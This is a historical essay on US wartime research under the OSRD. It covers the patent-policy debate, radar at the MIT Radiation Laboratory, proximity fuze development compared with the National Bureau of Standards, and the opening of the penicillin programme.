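Horace Gray, a dean at the University of Illinois, told a Senate subcommittee in October 1945 that the government should not tax citizens for research and then give companies a monopoly on the results. He called this "public taxation for private privilege". Kreeger, who quotes him, adds that private sponsors of research, by contrast, normally received ownership of the patents or an exclusive licence.

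Competitors could also complain. At a Senate hearing on atomic energy, Senator Eugene Millikin imagined two large companies, only one with government research contracts. The other could say that its taxes had helped pay for its rival's patents. Senator Brien McMahon added that the government might have had the second company make tanks, which would bring it no peacetime advantage. The first company might owe its lead to the war work it happened to receive.

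Critics feared that this would strengthen companies that were already dominant. Between 1940 and 1944, federal agencies together paid nearly 2,000 companies about $1 billion for research and development. Two thirds went to the 68 largest companies, and more than a third to the top ten. Most of this money did not come from the OSRD, but the OSRD's industrial contracts added to the concentration. Its payment formula was also open to criticism. A company received overhead at 100 per cent of its labour costs and usually kept its patents, while a university under the short form received 50 per cent and gave up control of its patents.

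Bush defended the policy in a letter from the OSRD (1945) to the Justice Department, which was considering a rule that would give the government ownership under all its research contracts. He argued that contractors often brought know-how and invested substantial time, money and staff, and that the government should in fairness recognise this. He wrote that his office could not have achieved what it did if such a rule had existed in 1940.

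Bush was stricter with his own staff than with contractors. The OSRD required its technical personnel to give up all rights to inventions they made on the job, and Bush said that contractors trusted them partly for this reason. A company would hesitate to show its work to an official who might patent an improvement on it. Treating the two groups differently was consistent if a contractor's earlier investment justified its claim, because an OSRD official usually had no such investment to protect.

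Robert Patterson, then Under Secretary of War, had made a more practical case in a letter that Bush endorsed. He argued that the government could not compel productive research, and that often only a few companies were qualified to do it. These companies had developed their skill by competing in a commercial market and were unwilling to sell inventions that might be valuable there. Some could not promise the government ownership because their scientists had kept part of the rights. Others would charge more to cover their accumulated knowledge and the loss of exclusive commercial rights.

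Kreeger replied that the OSRD had used the same payment formula whichever clause a contract contained, so patent ownership had made no difference to the cost. This is weak evidence against Patterson, because a company that disliked the patent terms could not raise its price under the fixed formula. It could only refuse the work or, less visibly, assign weaker staff to it.

His examples of companies that gave up patents are more useful. The Quartermaster Corps, the Army's supply branch, began asking for ownership of patents in late 1944 and got it in about half its research contracts over roughly the next six months, even though other branches offered companies better terms. The Rubber Reserve Company, a federal corporation, still found contractors even though it could open inventions from its synthetic rubber contracts to the whole industry. But the Quartermaster Corps obtained only 14 such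 contracts, and it dropped the demand when a company gave good reasons for objecting. In synthetic rubber, each company could expect to use its rivals' inventions, which made it easier to share its own results.

Bush also argued that a company might not spend money on developing an invention without exclusive rights. Kreeger answered by citing the Alien Property Custodian, who held patents seized from enemy owners. From 1942 to 1945, the Custodian offered free, non-exclusive licences on some 22,000 inventions and issued about 1,800 licences to nearly 1,000 users. Only seven applicants began to seek exclusive rights, and none completed the process. This shows that many companies would use an invention without a monopoly, although an invention that was already patented may need less development than a new device from a wartime laboratory.

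The companies' refusals of the NDRC's first terms remain the best evidence for Bush's side, because the committee needed the companies and could not force them to accept. The refusals support an exception for companies with valuable work of their own, but they do not show that every company needed the same terms, or why about half the university contracts should have had them. By January 1947, the War Department was prepared to distinguish between contractors in this way. In a letter filed with the OSRD's, it told President Truman that it would try to obtain ownership from universities and research organisations, which had no commercial patent position to protect.

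The Attorney General proposed a narrower exception in May 1947. The government would normally own the inventions it paid for. In an emergency, if it could find no qualified contractor on those terms, a company could keep the commercial rights to inventions to which it had already made a substantial contribution of its own. The company would have to give the government a free licence and put the invention into adequate commercial use within a set period. Under that rule, the radio company might have kept the commercial rights to its tube because of its earlier work on the glass seal, but it could not have left the tube unused.

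## Radar at the MIT Radiation Laboratory, 1940–1945

Radar was the NDRC's largest research programme, and most of the work took place at a central laboratory run by MIT, the Radiation Laboratory. It opened in November 1940 to exploit the cavity magnetron, a British invention that generated very short radio waves at high power. Nearly half of the radar that American forces had received by 1945 was built to the laboratory's designs. The laboratory is the OSRD's best-known success with a university contract, but Britain also developed excellent radar in state-run laboratories.

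### Why short wavelengths mattered

A radar set sends out a very short pulse of radio waves and picks up the echo from anything the pulse hits. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so the delay before the echo arrives gives the distance to the object:

distance = (speed of light × delay) ÷ 2

Radar finds an object's distance by multiplying the echo's delay by the speed of light and dividing by two, because the pulse travels out and back. If an echo arrives after 100 millionths of a second, the object is 15 kilometres away. According to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar* (1945), an official American account, wartime sets could measure distance to within 5 or 10 yards.

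To find the object's direction, the set sends its pulses out in a beam, and the operator turns the antenna until the echo is strongest. The width of the beam depends on the wavelength and the size of the antenna:

beam width in radians ≈ wavelength ÷ antenna diameter

At the start of the war, the shortest wavelength for which engineers had good equipment was about 1.5 metres, but the magnetron worked at 10 centimetres.

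| Wavelength | Dish diameter | Beam width | Width of the beam 10 km away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1 m | 0.1 radians (about 6°) | about 1 km |
| 1.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 radians (about 86°) | about 15 km |
| 1.5 m | 15 m | 0.1 radians (about 6°) | about 1 km |

The formula is only rough for a beam as wide as 86 degrees, but a beam that wide is useless for aiming a gun. At a wavelength of 1.5 metres, a set would need a dish 15 metres across to produce as narrow a beam as the small dish does at 10 centimetres, and no aircraft could carry it.

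The National Defense Research Committee's 1946 summary report on radar lists further advantages of a narrow beam. A narrow beam concentrates the transmitter's power, so the set can detect objects farther away. It also distinguishes two aircraft flying close together, picks up fewer stray echoes from the ground and the waves, and is harder to jam. Long waves remained useful for some purposes, though, and the Army's pre-war set for early warning of air raids stayed in service throughout the war.

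### The cavity magnetron and the Tizard mission

Scientists understood the advantages of microwaves, which have wavelengths of a few centimetres, well before they could use them. The US Army's Signal Corps experimented with microwaves in the early 1930s but got echoes only from nearby targets, because no vacuum tube could produce enough power. British researchers had the same problem when they tried to fit radar into aircraft, since no generator they knew of produced more than about a hundredth of the power they needed at much shorter wavelengths.

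The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, sponsored a group at the University of Birmingham to work on the problem. In February 1940 its physicists John Randall and Harry Boot built the first cavity magnetron. It has a heated rod at the centre of a hollow copper block. Electrons fly from the rod towards the block, and a magnet bends their paths so that they circle the rod. As they pass the openings of cavities cut into the copper, they set up rapid electrical oscillations inside, much as air blown across the mouth of a bottle produces a note. The size of the cavities determines the wavelength of the radio waves produced. The version that reached America produced pulses of 10 kilowatts.

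In July 1940 the NDRC set up a Microwave Committee under Alfred Loomis, a lawyer who had turned to physics and owned a private laboratory at Tuxedo Park, New York. Researchers there spent the summer on microwave detection, but they too lacked a powerful enough tube. That September a British mission under Sir Henry Tizard, an adviser on air defence, came to Washington to exchange military secrets and showed Loomis's committee the magnetron.

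The British mission asked for a microwave radar small enough for a night fighter, because German bombers were attacking at night. It also suggested a radar set to direct anti-aircraft guns. Loomis added a third project, a radio navigation system for ships and aircraft that became known as Loran.

### A central laboratory at MIT

The Microwave Committee decided to create a special laboratory partly on the British pattern, although the NDRC's contract was new. According to the National Academies, civilian scientists were to run the laboratory without reporting directly to the military, roughly as Britain organised such work.

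The committee considered Bolling Field, a military airfield in Washington, before choosing MIT. According to Gross and Sampat, it chose MIT because the university already had a few scientists with microwave experience, could attract more, and was close to both the sea and Boston's airport, where the laboratory could test equipment. Compton, who headed both MIT and the NDRC division responsible for radar, had reservations about hosting the laboratory and stayed out of the formal decision.

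The laboratory started with a budget of $455,000. Research began on 10 November 1940, several months before MIT and the NDRC had a final contract. Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester, became director. The name "Radiation Laboratory" was meant to disguise its work as nuclear physics.

The first group had about 20 scientists, some of whom expected to finish the basic research within a year and go home. In January 1941 they had a crude radar working on an MIT roof. On 7 February a set designed for aircraft tracked a small plane out to two and a half miles. In March they flew one in an Army B-18 bomber and found it could detect ships and surfaced submarines as well as aircraft.

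When German submarines began sinking ships along the Atlantic coast in early 1942, the Radiation Laboratory's staff converted parts meant for night-fighter radar into sea-search sets and installed them in ten B-18s. The NDRC's practice of stating a general problem left room for this work, whereas a contract for a night-fighter set alone would have suited it poorly.

The laboratory had about 450 employees at the start of 1942, 1,700 at the end of that year and 2,700 a year later. Employment peaked at nearly 4,000 in August 1945, including about 1,200 scientists and engineers. They came from 69 academic institutions and from industry.

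After Pearl Harbor, some industrial members of the Microwave Committee objected to this growth, arguing that the laboratory was taking over engineering that belonged to companies. Loomis replied that its scientists needed to follow their designs through to use in the field, and the committee recommended a severalfold increase in research staff.

Another proposal was to divide the microwave work among several universities because the laboratory had become too big to run efficiently. Gross and Sampat, citing the laboratory's historian, Henry Guerlac, write that the NDRC refused because it concluded that a split would make the work less efficient and create security and coordination problems. Guerlac thought that some fundamental research could have gone elsewhere more easily, and Columbia University had a smaller laboratory working on magnetrons.

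The laboratory's structure helps to explain the decision. Some groups developed components, such as transmitters, receivers and antennas, while others designed complete systems for aircraft, ships or guns. A systems group worked out what a military task required and asked the component groups for the parts. As a result, a better tube developed for an aircraft could quickly go into a ship's radar. A systems group could not easily move to another university, because it would lose access to the people who made its parts.

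Work on radar countermeasures, which jam or deceive enemy radar, was easier to separate. The Radiation Laboratory set up a countermeasures group under Frederick Terman of Stanford soon after Pearl Harbor. In July 1942 the group moved to Harvard under its own contract and became the Radio Research Laboratory. Gross and Sampat attribute the move to the group's different aims, staff, culture and security requirements. They put the new laboratory's peak staff at roughly 800, while some accounts put it at 600.

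### The SCR-584 from rooftop to factory

The laboratory's anti-aircraft radar, which the Army called the SCR-584, shows how much work remained after a successful experiment. It had to track a moving aircraft accurately enough to aim a gun, but its beam was several degrees wide, so pointing the beam at the aircraft was not precise enough. Loomis proposed conical scanning, in which the antenna tilts the beam slightly away from the direction the dish points and spins it around that direction. The echo stays steady if the aircraft is dead ahead. If the aircraft is off to one side, the echo strengthens each time the beam swings towards it, and this variation drives motors that turn the dish until the echo is steady.

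By the end of May 1941 an experimental radar set was automatically tracking aircraft from an MIT roof. The scientists then put a version in a truck, using a machine-gun turret from General Electric to turn its four-foot dish. Bell Telephone Laboratories had meanwhile designed an electronic computer that took the aircraft's position from the radar and predicted where the gun should aim. The Army tested the radar and computer together in Virginia in February 1942. In more than sixty tracking runs, the typical error in distance was about twenty yards. On 2 April the Signal Corps ordered 1,256 sets, and it eventually bought nearly 1,700.

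The laboratory's leaders had expected to build a working model and hand it to a manufacturer, which would do the rest. According to the National Defense Research Committee's report, which DuBridge co-wrote, this rarely worked except with Western Electric, which could draw on Bell Laboratories and its own subcontractors. Most companies had never made microwave equipment, and the large radio firms soon had more war work than they could handle.

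The laboratory therefore had to find and train new manufacturers. A car manufacturer made the precision mounts for the SCR-584's antenna, and a lock manufacturer made waveguides, the metal pipes that carry microwaves inside a set. Each company sent engineers to MIT to learn about the equipment, prepared drawings for the laboratory to check, and usually built prototypes for testing before setting up a production line. The laboratory also supplied specifications and test instruments, helped design special tools, and arranged small trial orders before the large military ones. In the last two years of the war, company engineers usually joined a project near its beginning, and laboratory scientists stayed with it until the equipment was in use.

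The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy dates the finished combination of radar and computer to mid-1943, more than a year after the Army's order and two years after the rooftop trial. The first experimental radar had taken about two months. Philco brought another laboratory design into full production faster, in nine months, by making heavy use of MIT's staff and facilities.

When the services needed radar sets urgently, the laboratory had them built by hand. In 1941 the NDRC authorised a model shop to make small batches of new equipment. Soon after Pearl Harbor, the Army asked the shop for fifty harbour-defence radars, which it completed during 1942. Rush orders of this kind accounted for more than $30 million worth of equipment between 1943 and 1945.

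### Scientists at the front

New radar often failed to work as intended when its operators did not understand it, so the laboratory sent staff with it. One employee visited every Pacific base that had an SCR-584 radar and went ashore with one on the Philippine island of Luzon a few hours after the first troops landed. The laboratory opened a British branch in 1943, which sent staff into France after the invasion. Field staff reported problems by cable and in weekly teletype conferences, and new parts sometimes reached them within a week. For every person in the field, an estimated three to five people in Cambridge were designing, building and shipping what the field staff had asked for.

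Officers also came to MIT, averaging fifty a day in early 1945. The laboratory asked them to describe their tactical problem instead of specifying the size or power of the set they wanted. Its scientists then proposed a design and sometimes new tactics. DuBridge later wrote that the scientists did not wait for official requests and often had to persuade the services that they needed a new radar.

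The SCR-584 had its best-known success in the summer of 1944, against the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb that Germany launched at London. According to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, 105 V-1s crossed the English coast on one Sunday in late August, and only three reached London. Radar was only partly responsible, since fighters and barrage balloons also brought V-1s down, and the guns also had Bell's computer and the new proximity fuze. Fighters could not fly in bad weather, but radar-directed guns did as well on cloudy days as on clear ones. Sir Frederick Pile, who commanded Britain's anti-aircraft defences, asked for every American set available.

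### The cost and the output

MIT received $106.8 million from the OSRD, about $100 million of it through radar contracts, which used the short-form patent clause. Gross and Sampat credit the laboratory with supporting more than 100 different radar systems.

Manufacturing radar cost far more than researching it. Gross and Sampat estimate that the military bought over $3 billion of radar by 1945, more than the atomic bomb cost, and another $300 million of jamming equipment. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy puts radar deliveries at $2.7 billion by 1 July 1945, and the earlier cut-off may explain some of the difference. If nearly half of that $2.7 billion was for equipment based on the laboratory's designs, that equipment cost about $1.3 billion, and MIT's radar research cost around 8 cents for each dollar spent on it.

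In 1941, the Radiation Laboratory's first full year, no microwave sets reached the services for operational use. The radar that American forces had at the time of Pearl Harbor came from older Army and Navy programmes. By June 1943 the services had received nearly 6,000 sets of the laboratory's design and had ordered 22,000 more.

### Britain's state radar laboratory

If research contracts explain the Radiation Laboratory's success, a government laboratory should have struggled to match it. Britain's Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE) is the obvious test because it belonged to the Ministry of Aircraft Production and the state employed its scientists directly.

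British government scientists were ahead of the Americans in several fields. They set up an experimental radar in the spring of 1935, and by March 1938 five warning stations were guarding the Thames estuary. In August 1939 the Air Ministry asked for thirty night-fighter sets within thirty days, and all were in aircraft by the end of September. Britain was also the first to use airborne radar to bomb targets at night.

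The Radiation Laboratory depended on British experience with radar. Edward Bowen, a scientist from Britain's Telecommunications Research Establishment who came with the Tizard mission, stayed at MIT for more than two years. The National Defense Research Committee's report credits him with nearly all of the laboratory's early ideas about how to use microwaves. British scientists had learned what a night fighter needed, and Bowen could pass that on to physicists who had never designed a radar.

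American government laboratories had also developed good radar. By December 1941 the Navy's key ships had radar for air warning, surface search and gunnery. The Army had deployed long-range warning sets and radar for guns and searchlights. The Naval Research Laboratory and the Signal Corps had started all this work before the NDRC existed. Their successes and those of British government scientists show that good radar did not require research contracts.

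It is harder to say whether contracts did better than state employment. Britain and the United States shared almost everything they learned about radar, so neither the Radiation Laboratory nor TRE achieved its results alone. British scientists had also started earlier and faced a much closer threat of bombing. Pyle's preference for the SCR-584 is evidence for the American side, but a smaller government laboratory, not TRE, handled the British Army's radar problems. Britain also drew on work from outside its state laboratories, including the magnetron, which came from a university group working for the Admiralty.

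British research was also organised differently from American research. The 1968 edition of Baxter's history describes it as fragmented into many groups that depended heavily on military funding, but adds that the British "made the system work" with fewer resources. A single civilian agency was therefore not essential either.

The Radiation Laboratory and TRE resembled each other more than their legal positions suggest. TRE also recruited largely from university physics departments, and the National Defense Research Committee's report describes the two laboratories' outlook and methods as nearly the same. Both worked closely with officers who used their equipment. DuBridge (1946) called his own organisation a "quasi-governmental agency" in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*. MIT employed the staff, but the government set the general programme.

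The contract with MIT made the most difference at the start. In the autumn of 1940, the Army's and Navy's laboratories were busy getting existing radar into service, and the United States had no counterpart to Britain's Telecommunications Research Establishment. MIT had space and an administration ready, and its new laboratory had a working radar within about two months. A new government laboratory could take much longer just to open, as the NACA's engine laboratory at Cleveland did.

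Contracts also helped with recruitment. Scientists on leave from permanent jobs received pay based on their previous salaries, and the laboratory could move people between posts without renegotiating their pay. Because the country was still at peace, Bush had to persuade physicists to join, and they were more likely to agree to what might be only a year at MIT.

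## The proximity fuze, 1940–1945

Radar and a good computer could aim an anti-aircraft gun accurately, but the shell still had to burst at the right moment. The proximity fuze solved that problem with a small radio in the shell's nose. It also allows a comparison between contract and government research, because contractors developed the fuze for shells while the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, developed versions for bombs and rockets.

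### Why shells missed

A direct hit on an aircraft was so unlikely that gunners relied on shells that burst nearby and sprayed it with fragments. They set a time fuze just before firing, and it exploded the shell a chosen number of seconds later. The burst would move if gunners misjudged the range or the delay before firing, or if the fuze was made or set inaccurately. Baxter writes that it could occur anywhere along a thousand feet of the shell's path. The usual estimate in 1940 was that good gunners brought down one aircraft for every 2,500 rounds.

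According to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had spent a decade considering a fuze that would respond to the heat of an aircraft's engine, but could not solve the engineering problems. Allard traces the radio fuze programme to a requirement that Navy Captain Gilbert Hoover put to the NDRC in August 1940. Because the Navy had identified the need itself, Bush's later claim that the fuze "would not have arrived through conventional channels" can apply only to the solution.

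### How the radio fuze worked

The Navy's first fuze had to fit into the nose of a five-inch shell, in a space about the size of an ice-cream cone. The fuze contained a combined radio transmitter and receiver, an amplifier, an electronic switch, a battery and a detonator.

After the shell left the gun, the transmitter sent out continuous radio waves, and an aircraft in their path reflected some of them back. Because the shell and the aircraft were approaching each other, the echo had a slightly higher frequency than the original wave. This is the Doppler effect, which also raises the pitch of an approaching siren. In the fuze, the two waves combined to produce a much slower ripple, whose frequency was the difference between theirs:

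ripple frequency = (2 × closing speed) ÷ wavelength

The factor of two appears because the frequency shifts once on the way to the target and again on the way back.

The ripple grew stronger as the shell approached the target. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the VT Fuze* puts the trigger distance at about 70 feet. At that distance the amplified ripple was strong enough to turn on a thyratron, a gas-filled tube that acts as a switch. The thyratron released the electricity stored in a capacitor into the detonator, which set off the shell.

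Suppose a fuze transmits at 100 million cycles a second, which is within the range that NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes* gives for the bomb and rocket versions. The wavelength is 3 metres, so if the fuze and its target are closing head-on at 600 metres a second, the ripple frequency is 2 × 600 ÷ 3, or 400 cycles a second. The echo's frequency is only four parts in a million higher than the transmitted wave's, but the fuze has to detect only the ripple, which is slow enough for a simple amplifier. The fuze and target close the last 70 feet in about a twenty-eighth of a second, long enough for 14 ripples.

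Most shells would pass to one side of the aircraft, so the closing speed drops as they draw level. The formula therefore multiplies the result by the cosine of the angle between the shell's path and the line to the target. In the example, the ripple falls to 200 cycles a second at 60 degrees and to zero when the target is directly alongside.

Designers could use this change to time the burst. An exploding shell throws most of its fragments sideways and somewhat forward, so a burst too early or too late would miss even at close range. The National Defense Research Committee's *Radio Proximity Fuzes for Fin-Stabilized Missiles* (1946) explains that engineers could make the amplifier most sensitive to the ripple frequency expected when the target lay in the path of the densest fragments. A naval captain warned that without that match, the fuze would only destroy its own shell.

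### Firing a radio from a gun

Inventors in several countries had already patented proximity fuzes, but none had shown how to manufacture one. The main obstacle was the vacuum tube, which every radio then needed and which held delicate electrodes in a glass or metal envelope. Many of the tubes available in 1940 failed at 10 to 50 times gravity, and firing a five-inch shell accelerated its contents at about 20,000 times gravity. During firing, a tube weighing less than an ounce pressed on its support with more than 1,000 pounds of force. The shell also spun at up to 475 revolutions a second.

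Merle Tuve, a physicist at the Carnegie Institution's Department of Terrestrial Magnetism, led the work on shells. His group improvised its first tests. They mounted a small tube on a lead block and fired a bullet into the block, which gave the tube a shock of about 5,000 times gravity without damaging it. They set hearing-aid tubes in wax and dropped them from the roof of a three-storey building onto concrete. They also spun tubes in centrifuges and built a gun from steel tubing to fire them.

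Tuve's group then moved to naval guns. They first tried to recover the shells by parachute, but this worked poorly, so they fired them straight up and dug them out of the ground. On 20 April 1941 they fired a small transmitter from a 37-millimetre gun and could still hear its signal after it landed. On 8 May they fired seven five-inch shells over water and heard signals from only two or three.

A fuze needed four or five tubes, and the failure of any one would disable it. In a five-tube fuze, all the tubes would work about 90 per cent of the time if each were 98 per cent reliable (0.98⁵), but only 59 per cent of the time if each were 90 per cent reliable. The group therefore aimed for 98 per cent reliability per tube. When Sylvania first made the tubes on an assembly line, quality fell well below that standard, and the company had to improve its training and inspection.

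Ordinary dry batteries lasted only three or four months in the South Pacific, so Tuve's group and the National Carbon Company developed a battery that stayed inactive until the gun fired. The shock of firing broke a glass capsule of liquid, and the shell's spin spread the liquid between the battery's plates. The spin also removed mercury from a safety switch, so the fuze could not go off until the shell had left the gun. Tuve wanted no more than one burst near the muzzle in a million rounds, because a single accident could kill the gun crew and end the project.

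The Navy said it would approve large-scale production if half the fuzes in a trial worked, provided that factory workers rather than scientists had assembled them. On 29 January 1942, 52 per cent went off correctly as they neared the water at the end of a five-mile flight. The Navy soon committed $80 million to manufacturing. Research on the fuze had cost little more than $1 million by then.

### From the Carnegie Institution to Johns Hopkins

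Tuve's group was named Section T of the NDRC, after his initial. Its agreement with the Carnegie Institution was the NDRC's first research contract, and Bush headed both the NDRC and Carnegie. The contract called only for "preliminary experimental studies on new ordnance devices", which left Tuve free to investigate fuzes triggered by light, sound or radio. In September 1940, the British scientists of the Tizard mission told the Americans that they also thought radio the most promising, but they had made little progress and considered a fuze for shells extremely difficult.

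By mid-1941 the Navy was pressing so hard for the shell fuze that Section T transferred its other projects to the Bureau of Standards. Germany, by contrast, spread its effort over at least thirty designs, none of which entered service, and was still working on more than a dozen in 1944.

After the January 1942 trial, Tuve needed more space and staff to help manufacturers. The OSRD moved Section T out of the NDRC and put it directly under Bush. On 10 March, the OSRD signed a contract with Johns Hopkins University, which set up the Applied Physics Laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland. James Van Allen, a physicist who worked on the tubes, recalls in the University of Iowa's *The Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University* that the building was a large Chevrolet garage. The staff grew from fewer than 100 in April 1942 to more than 700 two years later.

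Johns Hopkins mainly provided management. One of its trustees, a bank vice president, supervised the administration, while Tuve and his colleagues brought the scientific programme with them. Baxter credits the arrangement with freeing the laboratory from civil service rules and slow government purchasing.

The Navy had a more direct role in the fuze work than at MIT. It transferred $2 million to the OSRD for the expansion, and Tuve reported to Bush through a naval officer, Commander William Parsons. According to Allard, Tuve had himself asked in September 1941 for "constant and unsolicited" advice from experienced officers. The fuze is therefore a weak example of the independence from military control that Bush later called essential to the OSRD. On 1 December 1944 the Navy took over the Johns Hopkins contract entirely. The laboratory still worked for the Navy in the early 1950s, by then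 mainly on guided missiles, according to *The Applied Physics Laboratory Research Center* in Physics Today.

### Mass production and its cost

In August 1941, Bush urged the Navy to order fuzes before anyone had finished developing them. That November the Navy hired the Crosley Corporation, a radio manufacturer, to begin pilot production. Factories were making about 500 fuzes a day in October 1942 and 40,000 a day by the end of 1944. Johns Hopkins APL puts total production by 14 August 1945 at 22,073,481 fuzes.

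The OSRD reduced the risk of failure by paying several companies to solve the same problem. In a 1944 letter that Johns Hopkins APL reprints, Tuve described five companies that had designed tubes that could survive being fired from a gun. One never got beyond laboratory production, another reached only 4,000 tubes a day, and a third reached 20,000. A fourth made two million tubes of such uneven quality that Section T set them aside. The fifth was making 260,000 a day. Sylvania eventually supplied 95 per cent of the tubes, and Howeth reports that the price of a tube fell from $5.05 in 1942 to 40 cents in 1945.

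Manufacturing the fuze cost far more than the research. The OSRD authorised $26.4 million for Section T, while Howeth puts production contracts at about $1,010 million. That is less than 3 cents of research for each dollar of production, compared with around 8 cents for MIT's radar. The fuze's actual ratio was somewhat higher, because the OSRD figure leaves out what the Navy paid for the laboratory after November 1944.

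Howeth's total averages about $46 a fuze, although he gives a unit cost of $732 in 1942 and $18 in 1945. Expensive early fuzes explain only part of the difference between the average and the 1945 cost, because factories made most of the 22 million in the last two years. The contracts may also have covered tooling or orders still unfilled when the war ended.

### Evidence from trials and combat

Most of the evidence comes from people and organisations involved in the programme. Baxter was the OSRD's official historian, Johns Hopkins APL described its own work, and Howeth was aboard the cruiser *Cleveland* for the main trial before combat.

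In that trial in August 1942, the *Cleveland* fired at radio-controlled aircraft over Chesapeake Bay, whose operators made them dodge. The ship destroyed all three available targets with four bursts, although only about a tenth of its gun crews had experience. Baxter dates the trial to 10 and 11 August, and Howeth dates it to 12 August. Three aircraft are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result persuaded the Navy to seek large quantities of the fuze as soon as possible.

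The fuze first brought down an enemy aircraft on 5 January 1943, when the cruiser *Helena* hit a Japanese dive bomber with its second salvo. According to Howeth, the Navy fired about 9,100 five-inch anti-aircraft shells with proximity fuzes and 27,200 with time fuzes over the whole of 1943, and it credited the proximity fuzes with 51 per cent of the hits. Shells with proximity fuzes made up a quarter of the total, so each was about three times as likely to score a hit as a shell with a time fuze. The fuze's supporters had predicted at least a threefold improvement, and perhaps a thirtyfold one.

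This was not a controlled comparison. Crews may have saved the new shells for the best targets, and when a ship fired both types at one aircraft, someone had to judge which had hit it. But the figures are still more informative than a count of aircraft shot down, because both fuzes were used in the same year on the same size of shell.

The fuze's effect on the V-1 flying bombs of 1944 is harder to isolate. Berl (1992) writes that a quarter of the bombs got through London's defences overall, but only one in twenty after the defences were reorganised in July. The British had moved their guns to the Channel coast and also begun using the proximity fuze there. Baxter concedes that it is impossible to divide the credit among the fuze, the SCR-584 radar and the gun computer.

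His weekly figures suggest that moving the guns does not fully explain their improvement. In the last four weeks of the main attack, the guns destroyed 24, 46, 67 and then 79 per cent of the V-1s they engaged. By his account, they had moved to the coast in the second week of July, before this improvement began. Howeth says success rose with the use of proximity fuzes, but the crews were also gaining practice. On the last day of large-scale attacks, guns brought down 68 of the 104 V-1s that radar detected, while fighters and barrage balloons together brought down 16.

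Allied commanders generally forbade using the fuze over land, because Germany might recover an unexploded shell and copy its fuze for use against Allied bombers. They lifted the ban on 16 December 1944, the day Germany attacked in the Ardennes. American howitzers were using the fuze two days later. It burst shells above the ground, so fragments could reach soldiers in trenches and foxholes. Earlier tests on targets in trenches had suggested that this could make long-range howitzer fire ten times as effective. General George Patton wrote in a letter that one bombardment had killed 702 Germans trying to cross a river, but the letter does not show how many Germans ordinary shells would have killed.

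Similar tests on bombs gave different results depending on how the tests were designed. The US Army Air Forces placed boards in foot-deep trenches and estimated that larger bombs with proximity fuzes would cause about ten times as many casualties as an equal aircraft load of small bombs that burst on contact. British testers gave more weight to the blast from contact bombs and put the advantage at four to one.

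### The government laboratory's fuzes

The NDRC also funded the Bureau of Standards' work on fuzes for bombs and rockets, through a section under Alexander Ellett, a physicist from the University of Iowa. The two programmes shared many ideas, but most of the Bureau's researchers were government employees.

| | Shell fuzes | Bomb and rocket fuzes |
|---|---|---|
| Main laboratory | Applied Physics Laboratory, run by Johns Hopkins | National Bureau of Standards |
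| Peak staff | More than 700 | More than 400, including Army and Navy groups |
| Shock of launch | About 20,000 times gravity | Very little for bombs; 100 to 1,000 times gravity for rockets |
| Number made | About 20 to 22 million | Fewer than 2 million |
| First combat use | January 1943 | February 1945 |

The 22 million total may include the Bureau's fuzes, so the range for shell fuzes allows for this. NIST's *World War II Research (1941-45)* counts bomb and rocket fuzes in the 1944 production figure that Johns Hopkins APL also uses.

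The Bureau's group of eight began work in December 1940. On 26 April 1941 an aircraft dropped six bombs fitted with the group's fuzes, and all six fuzes worked. Tuve's group was then still testing whether a transmitter could survive being fired from a gun. The Bureau's task was easier because a falling bomb accelerates much more gently than a shell in a gun.

Its later fuzes were also fairly reliable. The National Defense Research Committee reports that about 85 per cent of them worked as intended, with individual models ranging from 58 to 94 per cent. The Bureau's own staff wrote that account, but they based the figures on acceptance tests of thousands of fuzes. The figures are not directly comparable with the 52 per cent Section T achieved in January 1942, which came from an early trial of a harder design.

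Only about 20,000 of the Bureau's fuzes saw combat, for reasons that had little to do with their quality. The Army had first wanted them for use against German bombers, which became scarce before the fuzes were ready in quantity. Just before the Normandy landings, the Air Force decided not to use them because Germany might recover one. Until the autumn of 1944, secrecy also required that tubes for bomb and rocket fuzes break at between 10,000 and 20,000 times gravity. The Bureau's engineers had to reject some tubes for being too strong, because a captured fuze that contained them could have helped Germany make one for shells.

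Johns Hopkins APL argues that it could probably not have grown so fast under the restrictions that applied before the university took over. That is plausible, but the Bureau also expanded rapidly. A colleague of Harry Diamond, who led the Bureau's fuze work, remembered an informal "madhouse" where people got equipment without questions. Universities and companies also did much of the Bureau's development. Westinghouse and Zenith helped replace the batteries in its fuzes with a wind-driven generator, and Globe-Union found a way to print circuits on ceramic plates for a mortar fuze. The Bureau depended on contractors for some of its best engineering, while the contract laboratory worked under close naval supervision. Their results do not show that either form of employment produced better research.

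The weapons work had a lasting effect on the Bureau, whose normal job was to maintain measurement standards for science and industry. According to NIST, military projects came to dominate its work after the war. In 1953 a committee advised the Bureau to return to its original mission, and three fuze divisions with about 1,600 staff moved to the Army.

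## Penicillin and malaria drugs, 1941–1945

The government paid for the research on radar and the proximity fuze and bought the products. In drug research, the OSRD often needed companies that were spending their own money and could turn down a contract. It helped them produce penicillin in huge quantities, but research contracts played only a small part. It also collected a great deal of data on malaria drugs, with more secrecy than Bush wanted.

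### The Committee on Medical Research

The Committee on Medical Research had seven members. Four were civilians, including the chairman, A. N. Richards, and the Army, the Navy and the Public Health Service each had one representative. The committee first met on 31 July 1941, according to SNAC, a directory of archival records.

The National Research Council had formed panels of medical experts in 1940 to prepare for war but had no money for research. The new committee did, and it paid the Council to help set priorities and grade proposals. Hundreds of medical researchers served on these panels. Gross and Sampat cite a historian who called this the first sustained, large-scale use of peer review in biomedicine. Once a project began, the committee brought its investigators together, circulated non-confidential progress reports, and decided whether the work should continue.

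*The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) equates the programme's $21 million cost to about four hours of wartime military operations. It counts 590 contracts. The usual figure of about 570 probably excludes the 17 with other government agencies.

### Persuading companies to make penicillin

Penicillin, a substance produced by a mould, stops bacteria from growing. Alexander Fleming described this effect in 1929, and a decade later a team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began to purify the substance. By the summer of 1941 the team had shown that penicillin could cure deadly infections. But MIT Technology Review's *Medicine's Manhattan Project* (1999) recounts that they were still growing the mould in bedpans and recovering the drug from patients' urine.

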